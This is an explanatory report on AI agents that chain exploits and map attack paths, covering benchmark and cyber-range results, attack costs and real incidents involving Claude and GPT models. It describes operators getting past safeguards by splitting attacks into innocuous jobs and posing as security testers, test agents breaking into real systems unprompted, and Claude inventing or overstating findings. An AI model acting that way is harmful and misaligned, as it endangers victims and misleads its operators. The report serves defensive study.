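# Autonomous AI agents that chain exploits and map attack paths: the danger to banks, telecommunications and other critical systems, and how to defend them

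## How several small flaws become one breach

An intruder usually breaches a large computer network in steps. They get into one machine or account, often an unimportant one, use something they find there to get into a second, and continue until they can reach a valuable system. Until recently, most of this work needed a skilled person. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find software flaws, write programs that exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks on its own. Other companies' models soon matched it. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (which central banks own), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) warned that such models are an obvious concern for the financial system. Attackers already target banks and payment systems heavily, and these institutions depend on one another and on long chains of software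 from outside suppliers.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, though many vulnerabilities never have one. The software's maker fixes a vulnerability by issuing a patch, which protects only the customers who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maker, so no patch exists. Once a patch is public, the vulnerability is called an n-day, and an intruder can still use it against anyone who has not yet updated.

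A foothold is the first system or account that an intruder controls inside a network, and lateral movement is moving from there to other systems in the network. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits in which each makes the next possible. An attack path is broader, covering any route from an entry point to a valuable system. It can rely on stolen logins and excessive access rights as well as software flaws, so a bank could patch every product it owns and still have attack paths.

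### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

Security staff refer to a publicly known vulnerability by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, made up of a year and a serial number. Software makers, scanning tools and banks can then all use the same name for the same flaw. The catalogue is growing fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. A second tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

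A separate score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the bands as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The base score, which is the one usually published, depends partly on access, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, needs an account, or needs a user to click on something. It also depends on the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and systems. A flaw scores close to 10 only if access is easy and the damage is severe.

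FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the scoring system, stresses in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw has the same base score on a forgotten test machine as on a payments server. FIRST leaves each organisation to adjust the score using evidence of whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how exposed and important the affected machine is. Abdullahi (2026) makes the same case for this year's large number of CVE entries in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

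Independent severity scores have also become less common. In April 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, stopped routinely adding its own score when the body submitting a CVE had already supplied one. It also stopped promising further analysis of the entries it ranks lowest. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff could not keep up. NIST concedes that a flaw in the lowest group may still have a significant impact on affected systems.

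### An invented intrusion at a bank

Suppose a mid-sized bank runs a public web server for its branch finder and mortgage calculator. The server holds no customer data, but an outdated component has a flaw that lets outsiders read some private files. The bank's scanner has rated the flaw medium severity, and the bank plans to patch it during next month's maintenance window.

One of those files contains a password that an employee chose for the web application two years ago. The employee uses the same password for remote access to the bank's internal network, which requires only a password. The intruder tries it there and gains a foothold without needing a second exploit.

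The employee sometimes helps with backups and is allowed to use a shared administrator account for this. The job requires copying files from only a handful of servers, but during a migration somebody gave the account full rights on nearly every server, and nobody revoked them afterwards. The intruder uses the account to move laterally to the server with the payments database, where those rights are enough to read, change or delete payment records.

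Very little of this looks wrong to the staff monitoring the network, who see an employee log in and a backup account connect to a server. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin had the same difficulty in 2011, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). Its security staff at first mistook an intruder using valid credentials for a new colleague, and their director said they almost missed the intrusion.

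None of the bank's three weaknesses would have carried a critical rating. The web server flaw is easy to reach but directly exposes little. FIRST tells analysts to count only a final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve. In its example, which is more severe than the bank's flaw, a web server discloses the administrator's password in plain text to anyone who sends the right request. The analyst does not know whether the attacker can use that password anywhere, so the analyst scores only the disclosure. The score is 8.8, which is high but just short of critical. The reused password and the overpowered backup account have no score because CVE identifiers are for flaws in products, and these weaknesses are specific to one bank.

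Scores can also mislead once an attacker is inside the network. FIRST allows an organisation to lower the score of a flaw on a system that cannot be reached from the internet, and gives the example of a flaw in the database software MySQL whose score drops from 5.1 to 4.9. The reduction is small, and it is reasonable as long as attackers are outside. It is no longer justified for any internal machine that an attacker can reach from a foothold in the network.

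FIRST's rule for scoring flaws that work together is to combine the easiest access found anywhere in the chain with the worst damage. In its worked example, one flaw gives complete control of a machine, but only to somebody who already has an ordinary account there. Another lets a remote stranger run code with minor effects if a user cooperates. Together, they give the stranger complete control if a user cooperates. Under the same rule, the bank's chain falls in the critical band because anybody on the internet can exploit it without an account or a user's help, and the damage extends to the payments database.

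The rule is guidance for analysts, not part of the formal scoring, and it works only if somebody has noticed which flaws connect. It applies to the bank by analogy, because two of the links have no scores to combine. No public database could contain this sequence, and only the bank has the information to find it. Defenders draw attack graphs of their own networks to find sequences like this one.

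### How defenders describe the stages

Defenders had begun to think in sequences long before AI agents. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, written at Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven phases and called the whole a kill chain, after a term in military targeting:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder selects and studies the target.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs an exploit together with a program for remote control.
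3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code starts to run.
5. Installation: a hidden means of access makes the intruder's presence last.
6. Command and control: the machine connects back to the intruder, who can now steer it.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals or damages data, or moves on to other systems.

The model was an argument against concentrating on the exploit, because patching acts only on the fourth phase. An intruder with a new zero-day who reuses an old remote-control program or the same servers can still fail if defenders recognise those. Hutchins and his co-authors wrote that "just one mitigation breaks the chain" and concluded that intruders have no inherent advantage. Aldasoro and colleagues come close to the opposite view, arguing that a defender must protect every system all the time,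 while an attacker needs a single viable route. The two positions can be reconciled, because how much one measure achieves depends on how many routes remain. A second login factor would have stopped the invented intruder at the bank's remote access page, but it would not have blocked a different route to the same database.

The bank's case also fits the seven phases badly. The intruder sent no malicious package and installed nothing, and most of the attack falls into the last phase. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built a more detailed model of what happens after entry. It grew out of exercises in which one team imitated known intruders on a monitored part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to detect them. As Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the model's central distinction is between a tactic, which is the reason for an action,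 such as gaining a login or moving laterally, and a technique, which is the way of doing it. A procedure, the level below both, is the specific form in which a particular group has used a technique.

In these terms, the bank's intruder used one technique, Valid Accounts, first to get into the network and then to gain higher rights. Strom and colleagues give changing a bank balance in a database as an example of the tactic Impact. MITRE added that tactic in 2019 because the model had until then dealt mainly with theft of information. The catalogue has grown from 96 techniques under 9 tactics in 2015 to 227 techniques under 15 tactics for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026. The October release also added techniques that depend on AI.

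ATT&CK gives defenders a common language, but it is a poor checklist. Strom and colleagues warn that covering every technique is unrealistic and that many of the actions in the catalogue are ordinary. People use valid accounts all day, so an alarm for each login would make the malicious ones hard to find. Defenders therefore have to rely heavily on context and the order of events to identify an attack.

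### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. In an attack, it works in a loop. It sends a request to a system, which returns text such as an error message, a list of files or a refusal. The model uses that text to choose the next step, and the result becomes its next input. At the bank, the agent would try another account or machine if a login failed, and list what the account can reach if it succeeded. The kill chain paper assumed that a person would do this part, with "hands on the keyboard" once the remote connection was up.

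Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cyberattacks suit AI agents unusually well. An attack is a structured sequence of steps, which industry frameworks such as the kill chain and ATT&CK already describe. Each stage produces output that a machine can read, including system logs, code and catalogued vulnerabilities. Each step, such as trying a password, also quickly succeeds or fails, which tells the agent whether to continue or change course. Many other kinds of work lack such quick feedback. Someone who drafts a business plan, for example, may wait a year to learn whether it was any good. They add that models learn and improve fastest under the same conditions that make attacks suitable for agents. They say the turning point comes when a model can reliably link steps and adapt them to a target with little human oversight, and they name Mythos as the first to reach it.

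This is an inference from the nature of the task, and it holds better for some stages than others. An agent gets clear feedback when it tries a login or tests its access rights, but no error message will show whether an altered payment will settle before somebody reverses it, because that depends on the bank's procedures. Defenders can also corrupt the feedback with decoy systems, which Hutchins and his co-authors list among the available measures. An agent that trusts its inputs may waste effort on a decoy. According to the bulletin, defenders can use the same loop to find and close routes before an attacker tries them.

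Cost matters as much as skill because low prices change which flaws are worth an attacker's time. In July 2026 the bulletin put the price of running one full attack at roughly $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos, about a fifth of that on other leading models, and $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. These prices are for processing about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model takes in and produces, and not for a successful breach. A cheap model that fails costs the bank nothing. A skilled person would probably pass over a medium-severity flaw on a server with no customer data, but an agent can follow up hundreds of such leads.

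Autonomous agents also weaken one premise of the kill chain argument. Hutchins and his co-authors held that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep an intrusion economical, and that this reuse lets defenders detect them. If an agent can write new tools for each target at little cost, defenders will see less repetition.

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and finishing the attack

News about AI and hacking often fails to distinguish three achievements. Finding a vulnerability means showing that a flaw exists. Developing an exploit means using that flaw to reliably do something useful on a real system. Completing an attack means getting from the entry point to the goal in a particular network, including the steps that involve no software flaw, such as the bank's reused password.

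Far more vulnerabilities are disclosed than exploited. VulnCheck attributes most of this year's growth in CVEs to AI-assisted searching, but only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities are exploited, a share that Cornelißen describes as stable. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers count far fewer, with 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year against 10,740 disclosures in August alone. The two firms presumably define exploitation differently, so their figures should not be compared directly.

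On either count, most published flaws are never used in an attack, but both counts suggest that the number exploited is rising. If the share exploited is stable while the total has doubled, about twice as many flaws are being exploited. Google's count reached 141 in eight months, already more than its 127 for all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to the rapid use of high-risk exploits, not to a surge in zero-days. One of them suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI identify a flaw by comparing a patch with the old version of the software than to discover a new one.

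Neither set of figures covers the third achievement. A count of exploited vulnerabilities does not show how many intruders got past the first machine, and it leaves out intrusions that began with a stolen login. A model that finds a thousand flaws in a web browser may still be unable to cross a bank's internal network. Testing that ability requires running agents in a whole network, simulated or real, and recording how far they get.

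## What AI agents achieve in tests, and how to read the results

Researchers measure the hacking ability of AI models with three kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a short piece of hidden text, called a flag. In an exploit-writing benchmark, the model is given a known vulnerability in real software and must write a working exploit for it. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. A model can do well at one kind of test and badly at another, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to do.

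### Capture-the-flag tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses nearly 100 small tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the hardest tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic shared with selected partners, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a later AISI report in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

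Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved towards cyber ranges because these tasks are too simple and rarely include the monitoring that a real intruder would face.

The tasks also stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to 100% on the longest tasks in the collection, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The research organisation Epoch AI found that near-perfect scores on several early benchmarks had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The gap became visible only when researchers published harder tests.

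### Writing exploits for real software

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), one of those harder tests, contains 898 vulnerabilities that had affected real products. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn these into an exploit that runs code with rights the agent should not have, and it proves success by retrieving a protected flag. Another AI agent then checks that the exploit used the given vulnerability.

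Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 for 120 and GPT-5.4 for 54. No other model produced more than 15. The researchers had switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory, which makes the code and data an exploit uses harder to locate. When they switched the defences on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The defences therefore stopped at least 70% of each model's exploits and are worth keeping on, but they are not enough on their own.

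In other respects the counts are too low. Mythos Preview captured the flag another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90 times, by exploiting a different vulnerability from the one assigned. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. The two-hour limit also held down Mythos Preview's count. In a separate run with six hours per task, it was still adding successes well after the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress within 30 minutes.

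Scores have risen a lot since Wang and colleagues published their results in May. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports a success rate of 42.4% for the new model, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the original study. It lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3%. The comparison with May is only approximate, because OpenAI ran its own models in its own research environment and reported the best score at any effort setting.

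The same announcement shows that a perfect score on published vulnerabilities is a poor guide to performance on new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another exploit-writing test. Because the models' training data might have included those vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second version using only ones from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, though some of the drop may be because the new tasks are harder. The new version also gives a better measure of progress, because the gap between the two models is much wider. While working on the new version, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days.

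### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's ranges provide the best public evidence on whole attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of them, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, including stealing logins from a browser and breaking into a web application, to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted the vulnerabilities in sequence, so there is always a route to the end.

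Cooling Tower simulates a power plant and focuses on operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

News reports give conflicting success counts for these ranges, mostly because AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The version it tested in April completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer version, which did better on both ranges. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so the model's name alone does not identify which version AISI tested.

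| Range | Model and version | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
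| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April failure on Cooling Tower offers power plant operators little reassurance. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office-IT part of the range, so the result does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds 6 times in 10 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The true success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones may therefore be closer than their scores.

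An agent with a low success rate in tests can still be dangerous, because an attacker can run it repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures. On a real network, defenders might notice them and block later attempts.

### Zero Energy

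Zero Energy is a much harder range. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it without human help in every completed run.

AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range has three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent received the goal of gaining administrative control of the research group's Windows systems,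 but no advice on how to do it.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. More time or different instructions might have helped it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

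Several headlines featured the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, including Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median better reflects what a typical attempt needs, although a defender planning for bad cases should know the fastest time too. Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that building a test is different from passing it, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

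How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast they did it. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to check them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A bank that has closed every attack route it knows about could still be vulnerable to an agent that works out a new one.

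OpenAI classes both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. AISI considers Zero Energy evidence of the second ability.

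### Results from other testers

AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, and a single network cannot represent every bank or telecommunications operator. Other researchers have tested agents against a wider range of targets, mostly using earlier models.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities and on eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in total. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began from a foothold inside a network. With more concrete hints, its scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

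At the basic level, an agent on a web task received only the application's address. With the fullest hints, it was also told which pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack. The score roughly doubled, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the weaknesses rather than using them. An insider, or an intruder who has stolen a network diagram, could give an agent some of that information.

Agents also fail because attacks have many stages. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to combine known vulnerabilities into 1,148 ranges, each with three layers that an attacker had to cross in turn. Of the runs that broke through the first layer, 24.5% to 47.0% failed to get through the other two. If those two layers are equally hard, an agent has about a 73% to 87% chance of getting through each. At the same rates, an agent with six layers left after the first would get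 through them all only 15% to 43% of the time.

That projection is crude, since the layers of a real network differ and what an agent learns in one may help it in the next. It still suggests that defenders gain by making attack paths longer, even if no single barrier is perfect. Newer models probably fail less often at each step. AISI's results on Zero Energy are consistent with that, though AISI did not measure the same thing.

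Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top group, called Elite. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, so Astra's higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that people are not very good at predicting what a model will find difficult.

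Along the way, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to complete the chain.

On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59%. Evasion, the ability to avoid security tools, hardly changed, at 52% compared with 51%. The lack of progress in evasion is one of the few encouraging results for defenders in the recent tests, although a model that evades detection in half of its attempts is still dangerous.

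Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, while AISI reported that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. The conclusions differ partly because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, had many good protections, but AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which protects stored logins. Its systems also had no patches from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI says that expert testers got the model to run code in hardened browsers. Before accepting either conclusion, a reader would want to know which protections were switched on.

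### How fast results go out of date

AISI tracks progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for each small task, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024.

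Doubling every eight months multiplies a quantity by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. AISI said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and reached a similar estimate, a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's figure is for tasks that models have a 50% chance of completing, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

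These numbers should not be projected very far. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and the human times for most tasks are estimates. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so the trend up to February was fairly solid. But the latest models can now solve nearly all of the suite's tasks, so it can no longer measure progress since then. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and, according to Thesis9, sees no sign that progress is slowing.

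#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's supervision. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched February's closed models on the small tasks. It got only as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still used AISI's July estimate in September.

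OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag held, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the past lag does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so matching it could take longer. A bank that needs a year to reorganise its network should not count on the extra time.

#### The cost of an attack

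Cost estimates vary far more than progress estimates. Aldasoro and colleagues put an attack using 100 million tokens at between $50 and $10,000, depending on the model. Crisanto and colleagues repeated their figures for Mythos Preview and DeepSeek in September. AISI's figures are much lower. It paid about $85 for a 100-million-token range run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same run would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

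The likely explanation is that an agent resends much of the same text to the model at each step, and developers usually charge far less for text that the model has recently processed. The BIS estimate appears to apply the full price throughout. The Zero Energy figures also suggest a lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens for $168, or about $2.30 per million, whereas OpenAI's standard price for new input to GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million.

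The cost per successful attack is more useful to defenders than the cost per attempt. It is roughly the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so a $100 attempt that works one time in ten costs $1,000 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its cost per success there was about the same as its cost per attempt. The cost per success can't be calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones, because the model never completed the range. These figures exclude the attacker's other expenses, such as servers or stolen logins.

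### Which limits overstate the danger, and which understate it

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results overstate what a member of the public could do with the released versions. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. The researchers did not try to disguise the purpose of those attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and can restrict them.

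For other attackers, the relevant results are those with safeguards off. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Someone who steals an approved security researcher's account might also get access to a less restricted version of a closed model.

The tests also overstate the danger because they lack active defenders, and for closely watched networks this is probably the largest source of overstatement. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond. The Last Ones did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. Liu and colleagues included some defences and found that agents walked into decoy systems and left warning signs, though some also altered their attacks to get past protection on individual machines. No public result shows how often GPT-6.2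 Astra would succeed against a competent team. The tests overstate the danger less when the security team is off duty, and a 15.4-hour attack could begin on a Friday evening and finish before noon on Saturday.

In Zero Energy, a mistake in a router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold, although they had no logins. The result therefore overstates the danger from a complete outsider, but the mistake does little to weaken it as evidence about an intruder who has already got in. The invented bank intruder, who began with a reused password, had a better start than the models. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

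Zero Energy lacks some protections and patches, so it is easier to attack than the best-run real networks. Its results may overstate the danger to a particular bank, depending on what the bank has installed. But many organisations have old machines that cannot run the newest Windows protections, and few apply every patch immediately.

A small test network gives an agent less to search through but also fewer ways in. Zero Energy, for example, had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. For a large bank, with thousands of employees to deceive and decades of accumulated software, the missing ways in probably matter more than the easier search, so the test probably understates the danger. The result may not apply to a small firm that keeps almost everything with a well-run cloud provider.

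The goal was also narrow. The agent had to recover an administrator's scrambled password, which is far short of moving money or stopping a telephone exchange. Someone with that level of control could try many things, but the agent did not have to keep its access, steal data unnoticed or cause damage, so treating the result as a simulated disaster overstates the danger.

Limits on time, money and help, by contrast, lower the models' results. AISI found that recent models would probably have kept improving on The Last Ones beyond its budget of 100 million tokens. In Zero Energy, the models had no internet access, and no human helped when they were stuck. A determined criminal group could provide more tokens, internet access and human help, as well as better software around the model. AISI therefore describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That floor applies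 only to their ability in that kind of environment, so the damage they would do to a defended bank could be smaller.

### Questions to ask about a new result

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on?
2. Did the agent start outside the network or with a foothold, and did it have a login, a map or a description of the flaw?
3. Did the designers plant a route, and could the model have met the vulnerabilities in its training data?
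4. Was anyone watching, and could an alarm have ended the attack?
5. Is the headline figure the best run or the median, and how many attempts did the testers make?
6. Was the success rate still rising when the time or money ran out?
7. Who ran the test, and did the model's developer choose which results to publish?
8. Which protections does one's own network have that the test network lacked, and which weaknesses?

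## What has happened outside the tests

Spies and criminals have used AI agents to break into companies and governments since at least 2025. Agents have also broken into real systems when nobody asked them to. The table shows a grade for each main incident.

| Incident | What the AI did alone | What it reached | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the technical work, with people approving the main steps | A handful of about 30 targets | Moderate: one AI company's account, with no named victims |
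| Mexican government breach, 2025–26 | Most of the remote commands, with a person steering throughout | Nine agencies and a water utility's office network | Fairly strong: the attacker's own records, which two security firms studied |
| Thefts by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, 2026 | Nearly all the work in one large theft, less in others | Software suppliers and their customers | Moderate: one AI company's account |
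| OpenAI test agents, July 2026 | Everything, with nobody ordering an attack | Hugging Face's production servers and OpenAI's own systems | Strong: both companies' accounts and a partial outside review |
| AISI test agents, July 2026 | Everything, with nobody ordering an attack | Real people and organisations online, but no successful break-in | Fairly strong: a prompt disclosure by the tester itself |

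Much of this record comes from AI companies describing the misuse or failure of their own products. These companies have reasons to play down an incident, but also to make their models look powerful and their detection look effective.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Its targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and the victims it described were technology companies and government agencies.

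The operators built software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a login, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the riskiest decisions. They approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen logins for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

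The operators had reason to keep checking Claude's results, because it often overstated them and sometimes invented them. For instance, it reported logins that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models of late 2026 may do this less, but the Zero Energy results don't show whether they do, because an agent in that test could make false claims along the way and still succeed.

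*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes an intrusion from the campaign that closely resembles the invented one at the bank. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to send requests into the victim's internal cloud systems. It collected keys and service logins there and used them to reach other systems. The victim could have broken this attack path with ordinary controls, such as fixing the flaw, stopping the web server from contacting sensitive internal services, or giving each service account only the rights it needed.

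Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic named no victims and its 2025 report contained no technical traces for other investigators to look for. However, Anthropic is better placed than any victim to judge how the work was divided between people and AI, since it could see the operators' instructions to Claude.

### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into at least nine Mexican public bodies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reported the theft of 195 million citizen records, or 150 gigabytes of data. Mexico has far fewer people than that, so some people must appear in more than one record.

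Accounts of the breach differ on how many organizations were hit and how many people were behind it. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gave an early count of ten agencies and a financial institution. Later reports counted nine agencies. Most describe a single attacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

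Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data and did some of the work by hand. The attacker sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts, and Claude executed thousands of commands. These rough figures suggest that a person gave new instructions every few commands, much closer supervision than in the espionage campaign.

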